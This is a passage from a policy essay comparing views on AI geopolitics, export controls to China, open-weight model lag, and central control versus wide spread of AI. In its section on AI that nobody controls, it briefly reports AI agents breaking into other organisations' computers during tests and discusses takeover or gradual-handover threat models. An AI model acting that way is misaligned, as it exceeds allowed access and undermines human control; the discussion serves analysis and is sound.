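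But the premise holds only while a democracy remains a Shackled Leviathan, and leading the world in AI does not help it remain one. The drones that deter a foreign army can also follow protesters at home. Amodei accepts this, noting that AI tools need very few people to operate, which makes it easier for someone to seize power inside a democracy, and that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding.

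His reply is to build the limits into the plan. Most of these limits are still proposals, however, and each member of the coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, so it is unclear who would hold the United States to the coalition's standards. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have some leverage, since their companies supply essential chip-making machines and chips. At present, though, American lawmakers are putting pressure on allies. Bills before the Senate include proposals to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American export restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

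### Whether the lead can be held

The evidence for the fourth premise is mostly about chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In May 2026 Anthropic said American models were "at least several months" ahead, but called such estimates uncertain. One would expect so wide a gap in computing power to put Chinese models years behind.

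Anthropic blames loopholes for the difference. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese laboratories also train models on other models' answers, a technique called distillation, and collect those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

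More recent claims about the gap are hard to check. In October, according to Huxiu, Altman said that OpenAI's best unreleased models were far stronger than the best model of any Chinese company. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's unreleased models, and Altman probably hasn't seen all of the Chinese companies' unreleased models.

The controls have become stricter. The United States already banned the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give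 companies based in China, Russia or some twenty other countries more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain one. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

A rough calculation shows how long stricter controls could delay China. Amodei guessed in 2025 that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by three quarters each year. If both countries have the same methods, and ability depends only on methods and computing power, a country with a quarter of America's computing power would need a year to reach America's present level, or less if it also added chips. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that tighter controls would leave America with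 about eleven times China's computing power. The table gives the delay if China had that share of America's computing power, and for two larger shares.

| China's computing power as a share of America's | Delay if it stays the same | Delay if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 6 months | 4 months |
| One quarter | 12 months | 8 months |
| One eleventh | 21 months | 14 months |

On these assumptions, closing the loopholes could produce roughly the lead that Anthropic hopes for, but it would delay China rather than shut it out. The calculation leaves out distillation, which would shorten the delay, and AI that speeds up AI research, which might lengthen it. If loopholes explain today's small gap, the gap should widen noticeably as the November rule takes hold. If it stays at a few months, a likelier explanation is that copying an advance is much easier than making one, which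 would cast doubt on the fourth premise.

Keeping the lead also depends on politicians continuing to put it ahead of other goals. In the week before the rule, the Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, ETV Bharat reported.

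Beijing can also put pressure on Washington. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China threatened countermeasures against the new rule. It also reports that China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire at the end of November. An American government might reasonably give up some of its lead in AI to keep its factories supplied.

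### The cost of racing

Criticism of race rhetoric predates Altman's article. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that competition in AI could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They thought even talking about a race was risky, because people who believe they are in one behave accordingly.

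Amodei replies that a lead would ease the pressure to race. If America and China were neck and neck at every stage, he told the newsletter ChinaTalk, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology. A country that is a year ahead can spend three months testing a model and still be ahead. This is a serious point, because it makes safety a reason to seek a lead. But it works only if the leader spends the time on safety. A national lead over China also gives Anthropic no lead over OpenAI, and two American companies can race each other as recklessly as two countries can.

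Governments may not want to spend the time either. In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) quotes this alongside Trump's remark that America had to stay in front because "whoever wins AI wins".

The race argument can also weaken domestic oversight. In *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, Wang and Bequelin write that almost every serious proposal to restrain American AI companies meets the reply that it would help China. They agree that a world led by Beijing in AI would be more censored and more closely watched. But they argue that America can't win a race to the bottom, because the Chinese party-state can order companies about and seize personal data in ways that no democracy should copy.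 America's advantage is that people can challenge an AI system's decision and get redress, which makes hospitals and schools more willing to use AI. The argument does not justify all regulation, since some rules slow companies down without making anyone trust them more. But it does show that a government can undermine the third premise while pursuing the fourth.

Cooperation with China raises a similar difficulty. Anthropic expects safety talks to go best when America is far ahead, because America would then have more influence. But a weaker party may refuse an agreement that would keep it weak, particularly if it believes the stronger one wants to hold it back permanently. The evidence so far is mixed. Days after the November rule, China reported that both sides had pledged to cooperate more on AI at Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. The controls had therefore not ended discussion between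 the two countries, but such a pledge is easy to make.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and disputed that the two countries were racing to AGI at all. He found little evidence that the Chinese leadership was making an all-out attempt to build AGI first, and argued that American claims to the contrary could provoke such a race. Some of Anthropic's evidence fits his reading. Beijing's "AI+" programme, which Anthropic cites as a sign of Chinese ambition, is mainly about getting factories and offices to use AI, and an official goal of leading the world in AI need not mean building AGI.

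Defenders of a democratic lead can answer that they worry about what China could do. Even if its leaders have no interest in AGI today, they would surely become interested once someone showed that it worked, and a large stock of chips would let them catch up quickly. This reply preserves the case for export controls but undermines the case for haste, because America can take longer to test its models if China is not racing to build AGI.

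### Who gains, and what else could happen

The people who make this argument also make money from it. In *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Eurasia Group analyst Scott Bade told GZERO Media that Altman was trying to turn his industry into a "national champion" that the government would subsidise. Altman asked for data centres, which OpenAI needs. Anthropic asked for a crackdown on distillation, which would protect its product from cheap imitation. It also filed draft papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, as The Decoder noted in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

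A commercial motive does not make the argument false. Anthropic has also given up some customers for its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that it refuses to provide its models to firms anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China. The motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as Altman's comparison of unreleased models. It matters much less for the repression in Xinjiang, which sources outside the industry have documented extensively.

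The claim that there are only two options could be false even if a democratic lead is worth having, so it needs a separate test. This claim depends almost entirely on the first premise. If every lead becomes decisive, America and China can't stay evenly matched for long, and one of them ends up dominant. Otherwise, several other outcomes are possible. Amodei himself describes a world split into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no power can defeat the others and each represses its own population. Companies could also become too strong for any government to control, or capable AI could spread so widely that nobody leads.

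Altman's two futures also combine separate questions. In the first, democracies lead and access to AI is open, while in the second, authoritarian states lead and use AI to rule. But a democracy could lead and keep its best AI for its own armed forces, and companies under an authoritarian government could give away capable open-weight models, as Chinese companies often have. A voter who agrees that democracies should lead still has to decide how widely they should share their AI and how much of their lead they should be willing to give up for an agreement with China.

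## The view that a middle way must be found between central control and uncontrolled spread

A third group of writers is mainly concerned with how widely to share AI, and they think that central control and uncontrolled spread both end badly. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025), a technologist best known for his warnings about social media, drew the problem as a graph with two axes. AI's power goes to individuals, businesses, scientists and developing countries along the axis he called "Let It Rip", and to states or very rich companies along the one he called "Lock It Down".

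In Harris's account, both directions have benefits and dangers. If everyone can have AI, a 16-year-old can download the latest models and a developing country can train one on its own language. But fraud and deepfakes multiply, hackers can attack critical infrastructure more easily, and people with bad intentions get help with biology. Harris called this chaos. If only a few trusted organisations can have AI, it may reach the public more safely, but wealth concentrates in a few companies and states can watch everyone. He called this dystopia, and asked whom his audience would trust with a million times more power than anybody else. On his "narrow path" between the two, power comes with responsibility at every level.

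Harris's chaos is close to the Absent Leviathan and his dystopia is close to the Despotic Leviathan, though he describes who holds AI, while Acemoglu and Robinson describe the strength of state and society. His graph has two axes, so a country could be high on both, if everyone had good AI and the state had much better AI, or low on both, if nobody had much. Harris discusses neither case and treats the axes as opposite ends of one line.

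Aviv Ovadya, who works on using democratic methods to govern AI, had described the same two dangers in November 2023, in *Reinventing democracies’ infrastructures can cut the likelihood of dystopia by 85%* (Ovadya, 2023). The essay calls them "autocratic centralization", in which only powerful companies and authoritarian countries control extremely powerful AI, and "ungovernable decentralization", in which everyone has it and there are no guardrails. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center published the essay among more than 150 answers to a question about life in 2040.

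Ovadya put the chance of ending in one of these dystopias above 95 per cent without a far greater effort than anyone had yet made. He thought the chance of a dystopian 2040 could fall to 10 per cent if the world spent a tenth as much on reinventing democracy as on advancing AI, and also made AI safer and reached the necessary international agreements. The essay gives no model or method for either figure, so both are one informed person's judgement. The lower figure assumes several large changes at once, so it does not show how much the democratic reforms would achieve alone. The figures do show that Ovadya thinks the outcome depends mostly on what people do.

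### The case for central control

The strongest argument for control predates today's AI. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if a student could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed the physics departments, but somebody would have rediscovered or leaked the method. Even if they had confiscated all the glass, pieces would have stayed in the ground for years. In the scenario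 he calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police raids.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. In the default condition, police cannot reliably stop a determined individual, states have no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

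Ordinary policing would not be enough. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this last group, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each could destroy a city and police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy at least 80 cities. Threats of punishment would not help much, since these people are willing to suffer the consequences.

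Only near-perfect prevention would be enough, and Bostrom describes what it might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers in monitoring stations review anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Every country would need a similar system, because a single state that refused could shelter the person who releases the plague, so the argument for surveillance is also an argument for strong global governance.

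Bostrom does not recommend building any of this. He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and doesn't say whether the protection would be worth the danger. In a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a reader complains that critics often miss these caveats. Bostrom does establish that if mass destruction becomes easy enough, a free society can't rely on most people being decent. The hypothesis doesn't answer the factual question of whether widely available AI would make it that easy.

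### The case for spreading AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares this worry about destructive technology but gives nearly the opposite advice. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, and favouring those that give no central authority more power. He argues that free political orders do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of everyone against everyone and then rule by the strongest. He is therefore equally critical of people who want to spread AI without building defences and people who want to lock it down.

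His main example is a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and pocket testers detect the new virus from a single breath. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home when infected, and the disease dies out without compulsion.

Defensive technologies such as the filters can reduce the need for coercion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and that the 60 per cent who follow the advice infect nobody. Each infection then leads to an average of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 new ones, and the epidemic grows. If filters halve the spread, the average falls to 0.6 and the epidemic shrinks. The government can then leave the other 40 per cent alone instead of forcing some of them to comply.

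Buterin also argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points out that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. When a central body makes a mistake, everyone who follows it repeats the mistake. His other example, that government-funded virus research may have started the pandemic, is much less certain. He adds that armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that a government writing safety rules would by default exempt its own armed forces.

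Open-weight models also have more ordinary benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can adapt them and work on them together. A hospital that runs its own copy does not depend on a company that might cut off its access. But users can also remove the models' guardrails.

Buterin gives particular weight to the criticism that his original proposal needs time. People could install the filters and secure the computers if very capable AI were half a century away. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, they would also have to slow down the dangerous work, and his original proposal had no specific plan for that.

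### What each author puts in the middle

Harris has the least detailed plan. He would restrict manipulative AI companions for children, make developers liable for faulty products, protect whistleblowers and campaign against pervasive surveillance. These are reasonable measures, but none settles who should hold the strongest models. He relies mainly on common knowledge, arguing that once everyone knows that everyone else also finds the present course insane, the rational choice is to coordinate.

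This works if each developer would gladly stop as long as the others did, but it fails if some would rather carry on while the others stop, because knowing that their rivals are frightened only encourages them. The nuclear test ban, which Harris cites as a precedent, is a fair one, but it needed monitoring and enforcement as well as agreement, and he says people worked hard to build them.

Ovadya (2023), in *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, wants to combine "democratic centralization" with "democratic decentralization", and proposes citizens' assemblies as one foundation for both. Organisers select 40 to 800 people by lottery, pay them for their time (often 40 hours or more) and give them experts to question. AI systems translate and help to find points of agreement. Such an assembly could tell a company which principles its models should follow, or help governments decide whether to ban the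 open release of some models.

The method has had large trials, including an assembly that Meta ran across 32 countries in 19 languages. However, an assembly has legitimacy but no power of its own, so a company or government that convenes one can usually ignore its advice. Ovadya helped Twitter set up a pilot, which stalled when the company changed hands in 2022. This suggests that an assembly needs legal backing before it can protect anyone from a new owner. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) later set out levels of democratic governance for AI and argued that such governance is particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole.

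Buterin's middle way combines defensive technology, legal liability and, if those are not enough, a pause button. He would hold liable both the people who use AI and the companies that build it or offer it as a service, because the companies can afford to pay. He suggests extending liability to anyone whose equipment an AI system takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give data centre owners a good reason to secure their equipment. The pause would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment.

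Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, draws the line at AGI, which he defines as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He thinks nobody should build it until people know how to do so safely and can decide on it together. "Tool AI" would lack at least part of this combination. It might be brilliant at designing drugs but unable to do much else, or broadly useful but only under close human supervision. To keep developers from crossing the line, Aguirre would have governments track large-scale computing and set hard caps on the amount used to train and run a model.

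These proposals mostly address different problems, so a government could adopt parts of all four. They conflict over open release. Ovadya thinks the world might have to restrict it in some cases, while Buterin regards secrecy about technology as a mild form of the central control he opposes. They also conflict over limits on computing power, because Aguirre's caps would always apply and Buterin's pause would apply only in an emergency.

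### Whether this is one axis

"Centralised" can describe at least five separate things about AI, and a country can centralise some while dispersing others. The table shows two imaginary countries.

| What someone can hold | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power: the large data centres | Central: two companies own them | Dispersed: hundreds of firms, universities and cities own them |
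| Model weights: copies of the trained model | Central: the same two companies have the only copies | Dispersed: anyone can download them |
| Access: permission to use the models | Dispersed: any adult can, on equal terms | Dispersed: anyone with a computer can |
| Oversight: the right to inspect a use and stop it | Dispersed: courts, parliament and independent auditors each have it | Central: the security ministry alone has it |
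| Coercive force: command of police and armed drones | Dispersed: local police forces, and an army that answers to parliament | Central: the president commands them all |

On Harris's graph, Country A has central control of AI and Country B has uncontrolled spread. Yet a journalist would be much safer in Country A. She depends on two companies for her AI there, but she can go to court if one cuts her off. In Country B she can run any model at home, but the president can have her arrested and still controls the drones, despite the wide spread of model weights.

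If each of the five can only be central or dispersed, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and Harris's two extremes are two of them. Some of the other 30, including Country B's, would be terrible. But a government looking for the middle has many arrangements to compare, and neither Harris nor Ovadya gives a reason to think that almost all of them fail. Their arguments support the claim that there are two bad outcomes much more strongly than they support the claim that the space between them is narrow.

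The five partly depend on one another, so the single axis is partly right. A company that owns all the data centres can withdraw access, and a president with all the drones can seize the data centres. Oversight bodies need computing power of their own to test what a company tells them. Country A would stay free only while its courts could make the two companies obey, so it is less secure than it appears in the table.

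Central control also seems the more likely of the two extremes. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, argues that the early internet dispersed power by design, because anyone could publish or build on it without permission, while the most powerful AI systems depend on enormous amounts of capital, data and specialised hardware. He treats open-source and locally run models as exceptions. He goes too far when he puts the chance that AI will on balance help democracy at "effectively zero", and he supports that figure with no more calculation than Ovadya did. But his point about cost is a good one, because even a model that anyone can download needs expensive machines if it is large. Releasing the weights of the best models would therefore still leave much of the power with whoever owns the machines.

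*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) separates two distinctions that *d/acc* combines, one between tools for small groups and tools for big ones, and the other between defence and offence. An air filter and a missile shield are both defensive, but a household can use the filter alone, while the shield needs a state. Harris's claim that wide distribution leads to chaos holds only for tools that favour offence, so the width of his path depends heavily on the balance between offence and defence.

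### How far behind open-weight models are

Any plan to keep AI in a few hands has to deal with how fast others catch up. Researchers measure this by finding how much earlier a closed model reached the same level as an open-weight model. In May 2026 research listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Epoch AI had previously measured a three-month lag, and in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) it called the change since October 2025 a slight widening.

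In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers cyber tasks alone. According to the paper, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The lag in cyber ability was therefore shrinking, even though the lag in general ability was growing a little.

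These figures may be too small. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's figure would give a gap of eight months. However, the paper also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

Another finding seems to contradict the claim that the lag is short. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it set a record for open models but was still far behind the leading American models. They used 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser to measure how far each model could get towards a working attack. The American models averaged 76.2 per cent, and Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails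 frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Both findings can be true, because closed models improve so fast that a few months make a large difference. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, when the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. A closed model had reached that score only 3.4 months earlier, but by June the best closed model scored 60. Companies with closed models can therefore keep their lead indefinitely, even though each ability they develop soon becomes public. This lead helps if defenders need better AI than attackers have, but it only delays the danger from an ability that is disastrous in anyone's hands.

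Suppose a company finds in January that its new model is very good at attacking software, and sells it only to trusted customers. AISI's figures suggest that an open model with similar skill would appear between May and August. A bank that can repair its systems in weeks could use the company's model to find and fix its flaws before then, but a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years could not. The plan gives defenders a head start of several months, but it fails if they need the ability to stay scarce for longer.

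AI abilities keep spreading after someone publishes a model's weights. Buterin estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. Companies and governments with large machines would get a new ability within months, and individuals at home several years after that. The five-year figure is a rule of thumb, but it suggests there is more time to prepare for a lone attacker with his own computer than for a hostile state.

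These lags could change, because they depend on companies continuing to publish their best models and on how easily those companies can copy others. If the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing, by choice or on their government's orders, the lag could grow quickly. But permanent scarcity would require every company with a model that good to keep it private for ever, since a single release would end it. Anyone who wanted to guarantee that scarcity would probably have to control the computing power needed to train such models worldwide.

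### What is known about attack and defence

The offence-defence balance is harder to measure than the lag, and the best evidence covers only what AI models can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in 2023 models performed cyber tasks only at the level of an apprentice with less than a year's experience, but in 2025 they began to complete some that usually take an expert with ten years' experience. In biology and chemistry, they outperform researchers with PhDs at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These skills would help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, so the results don't show which of them gains more.

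In cyber security there is a good case that AI could give defenders an advantage over attackers. A software company can use AI to find flaws in its own code before it sells the program. Each later repair protects every customer who installs it. But many customers install repairs late or never, and an attacker needs only one flaw. Open models make this worse, because they are much cheaper to run and their safeguards are easy to bypass. AISI warned that defenders would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Well-run banks may therefore gain an advantage over attackers, while small towns and hospitals become more vulnerable.

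Biology looks worse for defenders, because a virus copies itself while a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. But an attacker also needs materials and practical skill, which give governments something to control other than AI. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody needs their own synthesis machine. This would centralize control of one dangerous step, and ordinary users of AI would hardly notice.

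When it is reasonable to distribute a model widely may depend on what the model can do. A model that is good at finding software flaws could reasonably be spread a few months after the people who maintain important software have had it, but one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen might not be reasonable to spread for many years. Harris's graph cannot show this difference because each axis represents AI as a single thing.

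### Whether the controls would create the tyranny

A body that can monitor and switch off every large computer can decide who gets to use AI. Opponents of strict controls argue that the controls are meant to prevent anyone from having this very power. They also have a good answer to the comparison with uranium, which governments already control fairly strictly. Uranium inspectors monitor enrichment plants and power stations, and don't need to know what people do with the electricity. People use AI chips for almost every kind of work, so an inspector who wants to stop only the dangerous uses may need to look at what users are doing.

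Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that the wrong ideology might capture a world government and end political progress. The second danger concerns whether bad rule could become permanent.

Under Buterin's proposed pause, each industrial AI chip would contain a lock that stopped it from working unless three international bodies, at least one with no military connection, all signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip at once, so that the bodies could not exempt an army or punish a newspaper. They would not need to see what the chips were computing, and ordinary laptops would have no lock.

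This answers the worry about spying, but because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing. Once hospitals and power grids depended on these chips, a government that had captured one of the bodies could extort everyone else by threatening to refuse. If two signatures were enough, no single body could do this, but two captured bodies could keep the chips running while the third warned of a catastrophe. The system would also have no control over chips that a country made without the lock.

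Permanent caps would also have to reach more and more people. If methods become four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, then after two years developers under a fixed cap could build what would take 16 times the cap today. To hold ability steady, governments would have to lower the cap to a sixteenth of its original level and gradually inspect smaller companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually people's homes. Aguirre can reply that the caps only need to last until people know how to build such systems safely, which is a fair answer if the science takes five years but a weak one if it takes fifty.

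The objection is therefore strongest against monitoring how people use AI and against controls that must last for decades. It is much weaker against background checks in high-risk laboratories or licensing for the few companies that make DNA. Supporters of the middle way can answer much of it by choosing controls that affect few people and by dividing the power to enforce them, as Country A does with oversight.

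### AI that nobody controls

Right after describing his narrow path, Harris said that "all this assumes that AI's power is controllable", and that he did not think it reliably was. Aguirre builds his whole argument on this doubt. If the race to AGI continues, he writes, the winner will be AI itself, because a system that is faster and more capable than people will take power or people will hand it over. Describing only two outcomes leaves out this possibility. It matters much less whether a state, a company or everyone holds an AI system if the system does not do what its holder wants. In 2026 leading laboratories disclosed that their own AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These incidents show that control can fail, but not that AI could keep power once people had noticed.

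The risk that developers lose control of a dangerous AI system depends about as much on how closely outsiders can check them as on how many there are. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 6 per cent with three developers (1 − 0.98³) and about 64 per cent with fifty. This comparison favours centralisation, but it assumes that the three are as careful as the fifty. If three secretive, unaccountable laboratories each have a 25 per cent chance of an accident, the total is about 58 per cent, nearly as high as with fifty careful developers. With only three laboratories, there might also be no other AI strong enough to help people resist a system that escaped.

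Buterin replies that much of the same defensive work would help against AI. A system trying to take over might hack computers, release a disease or persuade people to trust it. Secure software, clean air and tools that help people recognise manipulation would work equally well whether the attacker is a person or a machine. This is a strong reply to the idea of a sudden attack, but it barely addresses Aguirre's other possibility, a gradual handover like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

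Aguirre would prevent both by not building such systems, and he expects Tool AI to bring most of the benefits anyway. But his definition is hard to apply because developers can combine tools. A company might link a drug-design system, a planning system and a program that orders laboratory supplies, and create a system that is general and fairly autonomous even though each part is within the rules. Aguirre expects people to combine tools into larger systems, and requires that humans keep oversight of the result. An inspector would therefore have to examine how each company uses its tools together, which takes far more staff and intrusion than measuring computing power.

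## The view that there is no single choice to make

Altman and Harris disagree about where AI should go, but both ask their audiences to choose a path. A fourth group of writers doubts that there is one choice to make, and offers three independent arguments. Some think AI spreads too slowly for any one decision to settle much. Others point out that nobody is in a position to decide for everyone, or fear what governments will do once they believe a decisive moment has come.

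### Slow spread and repeated correction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will transform the world about as slowly as electricity did. They call AI "normal" because they expect its effects to be large but to take decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up the first step but does little for the others.

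For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity made hardly any difference to productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed anything wrong.

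If AI spreads like this, policy will be a long series of corrections. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They had not foreseen the crash, but they could act afterwards because the market survived it.

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI has improved enormously since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the present. But better AI would not by itself refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Economic data are a fairer test. Their 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require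 Extraordinary Government Intervention* reports that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, found average growth in the United States, unemployment below 5 per cent and rising employment even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These findings fit their theory, but the first years of a much faster change might look the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most pressing risks of AI include concentrated power, weaker democratic institutions and help for authoritarian governments, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their original essay. They expect these risks to grow gradually, which would give people many chances to act, for example when an agency buys an AI system or when a court hears the first complaint about it.

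In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members take the prospect of superintelligence much more seriously, disputes that caution slows anyone down. Its example is Grok, the AI built into the social network X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts.

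Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a company can release a chatbot in a day, while a hospital needs years to rebuild its routines around one. This is a good answer for hospitals, which patients can sue for harming them, but a secret police force that arrests the wrong people may face no penalty. Most of the constraints they describe, such as liability, professional codes and regulators, work only where people can hold powerful organisations to account. Their argument is therefore most convincing for countries already inside the corridor.

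They also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to adapt, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. They doubt that self-improvement would matter much, because regulation and the other outside obstacles would remain, but they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. In that case, a government that had relied entirely on correcting its policies later might not have time to do so.

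### Nobody decides for everyone

Even if AI spread quickly, somebody would have to be able to choose its path, and a society does not make decisions as a single actor. Suppose a city comes to watch its streets with face recognition through a series of smaller decisions, none of which was to watch everyone. A company offers the software, a police chief buys it out of an existing budget, a judge accepts its matches as evidence, and a newspaper complains too late to stop it.

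The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, has mapped who works on just one part of the field, the effects of AI on democracy. These people work on elections, citizens' deliberation, public services and social cohesion, and are spread across government, companies and civil society. Carnegie's paper describes their efforts as "diverse, fragmented, and boutique".

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions. That assumption makes it easy to believe in one great choice, because if parliaments, courts and firms are about to disappear, the only decision left is what to do about AGI beforehand. But if these institutions survive, each will keep making decisions for as long as it exists.

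The more people a plan depends on, the more easily it can fail. If six companies promise to slow down and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all six do is only about 53 per cent (0.9⁶). In practice each company watches the others, so one breach would probably lead to more, while visible compliance would make it easier for the rest to comply.

Still, countries have made collective decisions about technology before. Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official who led the work on the EU's data protection law, told Hendrix (2026), in *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, that the future is open and that people shape it together. His example is nuclear power. Governments passed laws on its risks before the first plants ran, and gave an international agency the right to inspect sites inside their countries. Germany later gave up nuclear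 power. These decisions refute the claim that societies can never choose, although Germany's decision did not bind France.

Diez (2026), in *Frontier Politics*, nearly reverses the sceptics' argument. He thinks a few companies are already choosing for everyone, and that the technologists are "creating facts on the ground, while the democrats are watching". He is right that a decision at OpenAI affects far more people than one in a town hall. But his evidence suggests that the companies have no plan for society. He quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, who asked for the next quarter's roadmap when he arrived and learned that there wasn't one, though the company has since made one. A few people can therefore hold great power without having chosen a political future for anyone.

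### The danger of emergency reasoning

If leaders believe one decision will settle the future, they have a strong reason to skip the usual procedures. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their 2026 essay in reply to Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They call a measure more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They accept that precaution is sometimes right but want stronger reasons for it.

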